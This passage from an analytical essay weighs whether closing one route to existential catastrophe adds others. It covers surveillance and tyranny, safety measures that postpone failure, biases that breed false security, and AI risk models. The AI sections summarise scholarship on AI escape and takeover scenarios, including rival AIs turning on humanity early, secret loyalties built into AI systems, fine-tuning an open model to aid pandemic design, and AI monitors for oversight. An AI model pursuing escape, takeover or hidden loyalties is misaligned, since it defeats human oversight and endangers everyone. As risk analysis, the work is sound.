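The two papers are compatible because Baum and colleagues are worried about extreme catastrophes. Backup equipment would still reduce d, because fewer disasters would stop the programme, and those that did would be so severe that many might have destroyed civilisation even without the warming. Cutting emissions would also help by reducing the hidden warming that could return.

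If one fragile programme were masking several degrees of warming, it could easily add more risk than it removed. A smaller programme that many countries could maintain would be much more likely to lower the total risk. It might lower the total further by making societies more resilient to other disasters, a possibility that Baum and colleagues leave for later research.

### Surveillance and permanent tyranny

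If any small group could destroy civilisation, governments would have to catch every group that tried. In one form of preventive policing that Bostrom considers, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would alert officials to suspicious behaviour. If the annual cost fell to about $140 per person, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

The same system could show a dictator every strike or coup while people were still planning it. Since one unmonitored country could shelter attackers, the system would have to cover the whole world, leaving dissidents nowhere to flee. A regime that controlled it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its subjects a better way to live. If the regime could last as long as humanity, its takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

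Bostrom notes that governments may have to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery could give them only hours or days to react. They might leave it switched off until they needed it, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone might later switch on for the wrong reasons. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve its use. He also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, if it prevented governments from building a worse one in a panic. He reaches no overall verdict, and he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

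Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much surveillance would add to the risk of permanent tyranny, but one can calculate how much would cancel its benefit. If small groups account for half of Ord's one-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics and surveillance eliminates their share, it removes a risk of about 1.7% this century. An added risk of tyranny of about one in 6,000 a year would offset this, and no government has lasted long enough to show that its own risk is lower.

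Surveillance could also add to other dangers. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people, so tighter control at home might make wars worse. If Ćirković is right that oppression makes some people want to destroy civilisation, surveillance might also create new attackers.

For a danger of the size Ord estimates, surveillance would probably add more risk through tyranny than it removed. Screening DNA orders would remove some of the same danger while giving governments much less power over their opponents. But if someone invented a weapon that let any individual kill everyone, catastrophe would be almost certain without surveillance, so surveillance would lower total risk even if it carried a 50% chance of permanent tyranny. If there is a 10% chance that such a weapon will appear this century, surveillance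 that reliably stopped it would lower total risk as long as the chance of permanent tyranny stayed below about 10%.

### Safety measures that postpone failure

Preventing small disasters could also make a later disaster of the same kind worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make this argument about AI in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Without it, she will fall soon and break a few bones, but the chalk would let her climb high enough that the fall may kill her. Giving it to her would therefore be a mistake.

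Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen eventually. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

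The second premise, stated carefully, is that ranking actions by how powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails gives the same order as ranking them by how bad we expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. Together, these premises imply that safety measures make things worse. The first premise matters because it makes the second plausible. If AI might never fail, we can't judge safety measures only by how powerful it would be if it did.

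Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing all harm requires far more precision than causing it. Developers could use AI to improve safety, but its ability to do harm might still outpace those improvements by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the damage would be.

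Another reply is that we could limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces most of the same obstacles, and that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and let the climber slow herself if she fell, so they might be worth installing even though she would climb higher with them.

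The third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that we should look beyond the first failure. In one of their examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first successful attack will be larger, because it will destroy the town, but saving the village is obviously still right. The example counts against the second premise, since the first disaster is larger but the world is better, although they treat holism as an objection to the third. They respond that later AI disasters are less certain than the terrorist's attacks, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. They accept that such cases are complicated.

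Suppose that without safety measures, AI is certain to fail early. This failure has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and if humanity survives, the shock will end AI development. With safety measures, AI fails later with probability q, and a late failure has a 20% chance of being existential, so the risk is 20% × q. The measures raise the risk from 1% to 20% if late failure is certain, and to 10% if q is 50%. They lower it only if q is below 5%, so the argument can hold even if its first premise is quite doubtful.

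It is much more sensitive to what happens after an early failure. Companies might repair their systems and carry on, even after thousands of deaths. If there is a 50% chance that they do, and a late failure is then certain, the risk without safety measures is 10.9%. In that case, safety measures lower the risk whenever q is below about 55%. If companies always carry on, the risk without safety measures is 20.8%, and the measures lower it slightly even if late failure is certain.

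The existential risk from late failure can never exceed the probability that a late failure occurs. If safety measures lowered that probability to 0.1%, the existential risk from late failure would be at most 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues also consider the possibility that the damage AI could do has no upper limit. Even a tiny chance of failure might then outweigh everything else in a calculation of expected damage, but not in one of total existential risk.

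Leaving aside whether safety research also speeds up AI development, closing a pathway adds more risk than it removes only if late failure remains fairly likely and an early disaster would probably have stopped development. Relying on such a disaster would mean accepting at least 10,000 deaths in the hope that people would then stop. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible response to their argument. If it held, such a ban could stop development without a disaster.

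## Why partial protection can feel like safety

A measure can lower total risk without adding any new danger and still lead people to overestimate how far the total has fallen. They might overlook dangers that nobody has mentioned, misjudge how much the measure achieves, or mistake the elimination of one small danger for safety in general. Feeling protected might also make them less careful. Psychologists and economists have studied all of these errors, though mostly with car engines, toxic waste and floods.

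### Dangers missing from the list

Engineers use fault trees to map the ways something can go wrong, grouping related causes into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start, with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". One group of students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group did the same for a tree with three of the branches missing. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so the second group should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

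| Branches removed | Estimate for "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The students transferred only 16% of the missing share in one case and 28% in the other. Experienced garage mechanics did better but still transferred only about half.

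The right-hand column comes from the answers of students who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, not which group was wrong. But the answers in the bottom row imply that batteries, fuel and engine trouble together explain only about 15% of failures, which is hard to believe.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trusting the tree would be sensible if experts rarely left anything out. But Fischhoff, in *Risk*, describes how a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had placed them too close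 together.

Fischhoff adds that the long-run effect of an omission depends on whether people learn of it from experience or another source. Drivers learn what stops their cars from starting, but nobody can learn about a pathway to extinction by experiencing it. If people saw Ord's list without its one-in-30 risk from unforeseen human-caused dangers, and discounted that risk as heavily as the students discounted the missing branches, they would put it at less than 1%.

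### Why a list of causes seems more dangerous

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If H is a hypothesis and A is the alternative, people judge the probability of H to be

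P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s stands for support. "Unpacking" H, by naming its parts, usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

In one experiment with 120 Stanford students, those who estimated the share of deaths from natural causes as a whole put it at 58%. Those who estimated the parts separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

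Suppose someone considers "any existential catastrophe this century", finds one unit of support for it and nine against, and puts the total risk at 10%. If she instead considers four named pathways and finds 0.6 units of support for each, with the same nine against, total support rises to 2.4 units and her estimate to 21%, although nothing in the world has changed. A researcher who used the list before a pathway was closed and the single question afterwards would therefore record a large fall in perceived risk, even if the closure had achieved nothing.

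This doesn't tell us which estimate is closer to the truth, because a long list can make people overestimate a danger just as a short one can make them underestimate it. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, and it can reverse. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming unusual examples, such as death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease", made death from disease seem less likely. Support theory also implies that people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The theory therefore predicts the usual direction of the error better than its size.

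### Misjudging what a measure achieves

People who have thought of every pathway can still misjudge how much it helps to make one of them safer. Elga and colleagues tested this online with 2,072 people in the United States. Each participant played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk and divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent dangers. The aim was to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. Participants knew how likely each danger was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that likelihood.

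The best way to divide a budget among dangers depends on each danger's ratio s/a, where s is the chance of surviving the danger and a, its addressability, is how much spending the full budget on it would raise that chance. Money should go first to the danger with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two dangers should share the money, and so on until the budget runs out.

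Suppose the chances of surviving three dangers are 20%, 50% and 80%. Spending a full $100 million budget on one danger would add 40 percentage points to either of the first two chances, or 15 to the third. The best plan is to spend $87.5 million on the first danger and $12.5 million on the second, which brings both chances to 55%. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 8% to 24%, while an equal split would raise it to 18%.

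In the main experiment, 783 participants each solved six problems of this kind. They correctly favoured dangers that money could easily reduce, but they responded too little to how deadly each danger was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the participants' answers and to the best allocations. The weight on the chance of survival was 0.97 for participants and 3.63 for the best allocations. The weights on addressability, or how easily money could reduce a danger, were much closer, at 2.39 for participants and 2.98 for the best allocations.

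Elga and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly people spread the money. Entropy is zero if one danger receives everything and about 1.10 if all three receive the same amount. Participants averaged 1.03, while the best plans averaged 0.83. The best way to maximise the sum of the survival chances is to spend everything on the most addressable danger, so participants were not simply adding the chances when they should have multiplied them.

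Changing how the problems were presented didn't improve people's allocations. Another 797 people saw the problems described in terms of survival instead of disaster, and 492 also saw by how much the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. The multipliers may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw them failed a test question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

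These results measure how far people strayed from the best plan, but not how much their mistakes reduced the chance of survival. An equal split loses six percentage points in the example above, but the loss would usually be much smaller if the risks were low, because adding up the reductions would then be nearly right. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, so many of its dangers were far greater than most published estimates of real ones. Elga and colleagues note that they tested members of the public rather than policymakers.

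*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game with smaller risks and real money. In each of 100 rounds, players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which would cost them their whole bonus and any further earnings. They could make repeated small, fixed payments, each of which halved the remaining risk in that round. The first payment removed 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 from a 2.5% risk. Players spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

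Other experiments have found nearly the opposite mistake. When several things must all go right for success, people sometimes focus on the weakest and neglect the stronger ones, even when improving the stronger ones would help more. The direction of the error may therefore depend on how researchers present the problem.

*Needing Everything (or Just One Thing) to Go Right* (Wang, Baum and Critcher, 2023) reports seven studies in which people preferred to spread this kind of risk across more components. Ten independent pathways that each carry a 6.7% risk leave humanity with the same 50% chance of survival as one pathway with a 50% risk. If the preference extends to existential risk, the ten pathways might feel safer. But a preference about how to arrange risks is only indirect evidence of a false sense of security, and so is a badly divided budget, because someone can spend money on the wrong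 danger and know that she is still in trouble.

### The appeal of reducing a risk to zero

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) asked people to compare plans for cleaning up two imaginary waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the plans prevented six cases. Another prevented only five, but these included all four at the smaller site. This was the worst plan overall, yet 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the others, though not necessarily first. Psychologists call the preference for eliminating one risk over achieving a larger overall reduction zero-risk bias. An earlier study by Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) found that consumers would pay a lot to eliminate a risk completely.

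People may be thinking in proportions, since preventing all of four cases sounds better than preventing three-quarters of eight. There can also be good reasons to prefer eliminating a danger, because people can then stop worrying about it and may be able to stop paying for protection against it.

A preference for eliminating one danger completely can leave the total risk higher than it needs to be. If two independent pathways have risks of 10% and 3%, the total risk is 12.7%. Closing the smaller pathway lets people declare one danger over, but it lowers the total only to 10%. Halving the larger risk lowers the total to 7.9%, although both dangers remain.

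Fischhoff observes that people press officials to call things either safe or unsafe instead of treating safety as a matter of degree. This could make eliminating one danger seem to settle whether people are safe overall. He also cites Harriss and Hohenemser's 1978 analysis of mercury pollution controls. They concluded that the total amount of mercury released had not fallen, because many small polluters had replaced a few big ones. The controls would have looked very successful to anyone who tracked only the big polluters.

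### Building behind flood defences

Feeling safer can also change what people do. A levee is a river embankment that stops ordinary floods, but an extreme flood can still overwhelm it. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences attract people and buildings to land that will eventually flood anyway, a tendency now known as the levee effect.

Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared two urban and two rural areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where some places have had much better flood protection than others since the 1960s. Population density had risen faster in the better-protected areas, and death rates there were higher during the 2017 floods.

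The comparison covers only four areas, so it can't show that levees caused either difference. Governments may build levees where they expect towns to grow, and people who experience frequent floods may be better prepared for them. People who build behind a levee aren't necessarily making a mistake either, since it makes sense to use land more if floods become rarer.

Suppose a levee reduces the annual chance of a flood from 10% to 1%, and the value of the property behind it then grows fivefold. Expected annual damage halves, although any flood will be five times as destructive. The levee increases expected damage only if the property's value grows more than tenfold. Changed behaviour can therefore undo much of a measure's benefit without making the measure harmful.

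### Seat belts and bicycle helmets

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risks when they feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that American car safety rules had failed to reduce road deaths because drivers had become more reckless. Later evidence has been much less favourable. Cohen and Einav (2003) compared American states before and after they made seat belts compulsory. They found that the laws saved lives and found no significant sign that drivers compensated.

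Studies of bicycle helmets disagree too. Gamble and Walker (2016) had 80 people play a computer game in which they inflated a virtual balloon for money and lost the money if it burst. People wearing a helmet, which they were told was only there to hold an eye tracker, took more risks than people wearing a baseball cap. But Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour and found that 18 did not support risk compensation, two supported it and three were mixed.

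These results don't rule out risk compensation elsewhere. In a 2000 review, James Hedlund suggested that people are more likely to compensate when they notice a measure, it affects them, they have something to gain from taking more risk, and they are free to do so. Software that screens DNA orders would hardly change most people's behaviour, because they would never notice it. But a laboratory director who knew that new vaccines were available within days might approve a more dangerous experiment.

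### Stopping after one protective act

Someone who has taken one precaution may feel less need to take another. The psychologist Elke Weber called this "single-action bias" in the 1990s, after studying farmers in the American Midwest. Farmers who worried about climate change tended to change how they grew crops, change how they sold them, or support government action, but seldom did more than one. Perhaps a single action relieved their worry. They may also have picked the most useful response and judged that the others weren't worthwhile.

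Some experiments that once seemed to support a similar idea have failed to replicate. Mazar and Zhong (2010) reported that students who bought environmentally friendly products in a simulated shop were later more likely to cheat and steal than those who bought ordinary ones. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) tried three times to replicate the effect on cheating and failed. In a meta-analysis of whether one environmentally friendly act leads to others, Maki and colleagues (2019) found a small increase in people's intentions to do more, but little effect on what they did.

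There is better evidence that a weak policy can reduce support for a strong one. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in green energy plans by default. They suggest that the nudge gave people false hope of a painless solution. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the nudge would achieve little and that the tax would be cheaper than they had thought.

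But partial protection can also lead people to do more about a risk. Merk and colleagues (2016) let Germans spend money on carbon offsets. Those who had read about stratospheric geoengineering spent more than those who had not. Learning that scientists were considering such a drastic remedy may have convinced them that climate change was serious.

A visible success can also show that a problem can be solved. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and in 1988 its member states decided to eradicate polio. In the United States, however, success against tuberculosis was followed by a resurgence. After decades of falling infections, the federal government ended its dedicated funding for tuberculosis control in 1972, and cases rose by about a fifth between 1985 and 1992. The HIV epidemic was a major reason for the increase, so complacency was not the only cause.

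### What carries over to existential risk

No one seems to have published a study in which people estimate total existential risk before and after a pathway is closed. Elga and colleagues used existential dangers but asked only how to divide a budget, and players in the extinction game could lose only their earnings. A false sense of security about existential risk is therefore plausible but not established.

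The tendency to overlook missing pathways is probably the one that applies best to existential risk. Even mechanics made this mistake about cars, and nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. Fischhoff mentions that when weather forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and he suggests that their working conditions and training help to explain this. Forecasters find out by the next day whether it rained, but people who estimate the risk of extinction get no such feedback.

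The errors in dividing money are less certain to carry over, because officials and charities can hire analysts to calculate the best allocation, though the analysts would still have to know which dangers to include. Evidence from seat belts and helmets suggests that ordinary people will not automatically become reckless when governments protect them. A more serious worry is that a few laboratories, companies or armies will respond to better defences by doing more dangerous things, since they may know exactly how well protected they are and have a great deal to gain.

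People could also become too frightened. Support theory suggests that if campaigners responded to every success with a long list of the remaining threats, the public's estimate of total risk could rise just after the risk had fallen.

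## Many pathways in the case of AI

Unaligned AI is the largest danger in Ord's table, so it looks like the most valuable single pathway to close. On Ord's figures, solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, would cut total risk from 17.8% to 8.7% if every other risk stayed the same. But some people expect aligned AI to make the other dangers worse, and others expect it to remove most of them.

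### Why obedient AI could still be dangerous

Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give to whoever uses it. In his 2025 essay he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades known vaccines. A well-aligned system would refuse, but Nielsen doubts that every system would, because armies, open-source developers and people who value truth over caution would set different limits. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly released model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

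One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and attacked people in Japan with sarin and other weapons. Its leaders wanted to bring about an apocalypse but had limited success. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give a similar group the competence they lacked.

He thinks the best objection is that people would respond as they usually do, by screening DNA orders, policing dangerous groups and using AI for defence. He expects this to work for a while. He worries that, over the longer term, capabilities could jump faster than institutions adapt, and he recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

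Nielsen also argues that alignment research speeds up progress toward superintelligence. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment. Nobody earns much by keeping dangerous technologies from spreading. Researchers who make AI controllable therefore reduce the risk of a takeover but make the other dangers arrive sooner.

The benefit of solving alignment depends partly on how much the research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 30 years, brings a one-off 10% risk of takeover, and then creates a 0.5% annual risk that somebody uses it to cause an existential catastrophe. The total risk over a century is 36.6%. Solving alignment lowers this to 29.5% by removing the takeover risk. If the same research also brings superintelligence forward by ten years, the total is 33.0%, so the acceleration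 cancels about half the benefit. An acceleration of 21 years would cancel all of it.

Nielsen's case is stronger if a faster arrival also leaves governments less prepared. If the annual risk rose from 0.5% to 0.6% in the accelerated case, the total risk would be 38.1%, and solving alignment would have made the world slightly more dangerous. So even if alignment makes AI easier to sell, the argument holds only if the effect on timing, preparedness or both is fairly large. Nielsen doesn't estimate either effect.

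### Routes that survive alignment

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the risks into four causes, which are malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Alignment directly addresses only rogue AIs. It may help with the others, but a company can still cut corners in a race, and a user can still ask for something terrible.

A small group might use obedient AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems. Such a system would be well aligned with whoever planted the loyalty.

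*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by someone affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, raises a similar worry about governments. AIs working as officials would not leak, resign or blow the whistle if a president told them to pursue political opponents. Existing laws don't anticipate large-scale automated surveillance, and courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adopt AI.

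According to the essay, training AI to refuse to take part in a power grab is inadequate. An AI working in a classified setting can't go home, read the news and talk to its neighbours, so it may not know what its work is for. Letting it expose its own government would also let it make a decision that the author doesn't want AI to make. The essay instead favours oversight, for instance by AI monitors that could inspect secret records and then have their memories erased.

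However, an AI could fall somewhere between obedience and heroism. Refusing a flagrantly illegal order takes much less independence than leaking secrets, and armies already expect human soldiers to do so. A coup in one country would also fall well short of a permanent worldwide tyranny.

Humanity could also lose control without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its employer wanted, because employers who kept people in charge would lose out to competitors.

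Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, had described a similar "gradual takeover", in which companies, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to AI because it does the work well, until it makes all the decisions and people have built too much around it to turn back.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people might keep the right to overrule machines, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes existential only when no realistic way back remains. It could happen while people were alive and materially comfortable, which makes it hard to recognise in time. But people in that position might also still have the means to organise and reverse it.

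The accumulative pathway in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* doesn't require AI to take over either. The paper illustrates it with an imaginary world in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, small laboratories design pathogens, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes others harder to handle. For example, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, which weakens democracy further.

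Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate its probability or say where the point of no return would be. But it shows why alignment might leave much of the danger in place, since the propagandists, criminals and governments in it mostly get what they want from AI. In the 2030 essay, the author similarly guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many failures, with no single event to blame.

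Alignment would close more or fewer of these routes depending on what it includes. An AI that merely obeys its user offers much less protection than one that also refuses to help cause a catastrophe.

| Route | AI obeys its users | AI also refuses catastrophic requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Closed | Closed |
| Terrorists using AI to make a virus | Open | Closed only if every capable system refuses |
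| Seizure of power by a small group | Open, and perhaps easier | Less likely, if AI can recognise what is happening |
| Gradual disempowerment | Open | Open |
| Accumulated disruption | Mostly open | Partly open |

The table leaves out a more ambitious kind of alignment, in which AI actively protects humanity.

### Could aligned AI close the other pathways?

Several people who commented on Nielsen's essay thought he had underrated this possibility. One argued that slowing dangerous technologies and strengthening defences can only delay catastrophe, whereas an aligned superintelligence, if people could build one, might protect humanity permanently and more reliably than any human institution. Another suggested giving AI a principle such as not developing technologies that institutions can't keep up with. People foresaw the danger of nuclear chain reactions early, and have foreseen the danger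 of mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise) before anyone has made them, so a superintelligence should be able to foresee such dangers at least as well.

This is the strongest reply to Nielsen because it implies that alignment would reduce the other risks as well as the risk from AI itself. If aligned AI also halved each of the other risks in Ord's table, the total would fall to 4.4%, and if it cut each by 90%, the total would fall to 0.9%. The other risks would have to slightly more than double to cancel the benefit of alignment.

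The idea is common even among people who mainly study how AI could go wrong. Barrett and Baum (2016) note in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* that a good outcome from superintelligence could help with other global catastrophic risks. The idea is also the version of the time of perils hypothesis that Thorstad discusses only in a footnote.

AI probably favours defence against some dangers but not others. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that it will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Small hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every software update and watch their networks all night, but they could afford AI agents to do it. Attackers may gain at first by adopting the technology sooner. The author is less sure about biological weapons. Better vaccines, protective equipment and early detection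 would help, but they have to reach people before the pathogen does.

The essay suggests that if intelligence increases with computing power, and responsible people control most of the computers, they could out-think attackers in many settings. Nielsen would answer that attack can be easier than defence, and that superior intelligence helps only if an effective defence is possible. A nuclear weapon is a relatively simple device, yet decades of work by much richer defenders haven't produced a reliable shield against a large attack.

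The commenter who hoped for permanent protection also thought that a superintelligence able to guarantee everyone's safety would have to displace existing governments, which would resist. The commenter therefore expected that people who solved the technical problem would end up with a superintelligence loyal to one state or company. Someone else replied that developers could limit the superintelligence to giving advice, or to intervening only against existential dangers. This might work, but the developers would have to agree to the limit, and a system able to stop every existential danger could also do much else.

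Aligned AI will bring lasting safety only if a protective system arrives before hostile actors get equally capable ones, or if defence is easy enough that arriving later is not fatal. Its controllers must also use it to protect people rather than rule them, and it must stay aligned as it changes. Nielsen's claim that alignment work is counterproductive holds only if cheap means of destroying humanity are attainable, unrestricted AI spreads, and aligned AI fails to produce defences in time. These conditions mostly concern technologies nobody has built, so confidence on either side is hard to justify.

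Even if Nielsen is right about where the danger comes from, alignment still affects what people should do. As another commenter observed, if people can control superintelligence, the sensible strategy is for companies and nations to coordinate its development. If they can't, the options include pausing development or preparing to live alongside machines that set their own goals.

### Many steps or many routes

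Estimates of the risk from AI also depend on how the estimator structures the problem. The EA Forum post *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models, in which disaster requires every condition to hold, from disjunctive models, in which any one condition is enough. Disaster is therefore at most as likely as the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as likely as the most likely condition in a disjunctive one.

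The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes the conjunctive approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation, and asks how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
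| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

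Splitting a path to disaster into many steps can make the estimated risk too low. If six steps each have a 90% probability, the chance of disaster is 53%, but someone who cautiously put each at 70% would get only 12%. People may also forget to estimate each step's probability as if the earlier steps had already happened. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, its developers have evidently failed to control it, and a further failure should seem more likely than it did at the start.

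The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with an explicit precondition that some systems know they are AIs and can tell training from deployment. If the original probabilities already allowed for this, adding it should not change the overall probability. But a reader who gave the precondition an 80% probability and multiplied by that too would lower the result by a fifth.

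Carlsmith checked for this sort of effect by compressing the argument into three premises, and again got about 5%. He thought the check did little to remove bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. His estimate also covers only one pathway, catastrophes centred on misaligned AI seeking power. The other 95% therefore includes other AI catastrophes, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people.

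Sotala worries that a single detailed story about an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and conquers the world makes it easy for people to dismiss the danger because it is so specific. He therefore lists alternatives for each stage of the story. An AI might need only one "crucial capability", such as skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, out of moral conviction or in desperation. It might also stay officially confined but run a company in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody dares to ignore it.

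One of his scenarios has many rival AIs, none of them very powerful. Each expects a stronger rival to appear soon, so it turns against humanity early. Its chance of success is low, but waiting would lower it further. Society suffers catastrophic damage before it contains the AIs. A safety plan based only on watching for superintelligence would miss this danger.

People can overestimate a risk if they treat alternative pathways as independent. Suppose that a dangerous AI has three ways of getting free, each with a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 66%. If all three work exactly when its developers are careless, the chance is still 30%. Many of Sotala's alternatives are also options within a single scenario, so another option adds much less risk if the first would already have worked.

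Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, much higher than Carlsmith's estimate. He thinks that for humanity to survive, researchers must solve alignment, the organisations that build AI must function well enough to use it safely, and someone must find a way of deploying it that prevents others from destroying the world. If three such conditions each had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be 12.5%.

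Soares accepts that the hurdles are not independent. A world competent enough to clear one would probably do better at the others, so the true chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He remains pessimistic because he sees little sign of that competence, citing the American government's handling of COVID-19. His model also assumes that an early misaligned AI could defeat humanity. If the chance of that were only 50%, the 87.5% risk in the example would fall to about 44%. Like Carlsmith, he leaves out misuse, which he thinks would be a more manageable risk once people had cleared the other hurdles.

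Both layouts simplify matters, and a realistic model would probably contain ANDs and ORs. Barrett and Baum build one using a fault tree, the kind of diagram that Fischhoff's students saw for car failures. At the top are six conditions that must all hold for a superintelligence to seize control and cause a catastrophe:

- superintelligence is possible through repeated self-improvement
- people create an AI that can begin the process
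- attempts to contain it fail
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it doesn't develop safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Below these, the tree branches into alternatives. For example, the first self-improving AI might be a new design or a computer emulation of a human brain. Its goals might be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, because the theory is wrong, because of a coding error or because an adversary interferes. Preventing brain emulation would leave the other ways of creating such an AI open, but reliably giving every such AI safe goals would block all of these pathways.

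Barrett and Baum don't put probabilities on the tree. Where they don't know whether any one of several safety measures would be enough or all of them would be necessary, they draw a gate marked "AND/OR?". If two measures each fail half the time, independently, protection fails 25% of the time when either one is enough and 75% of the time when both are needed. The tree also covers only takeover by a superintelligence, so it omits most of the routes to catastrophe that would remain if alignment were solved.

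### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival instead of disaster. They think the main ways for humanity to survive AI over the next few thousand years are:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful
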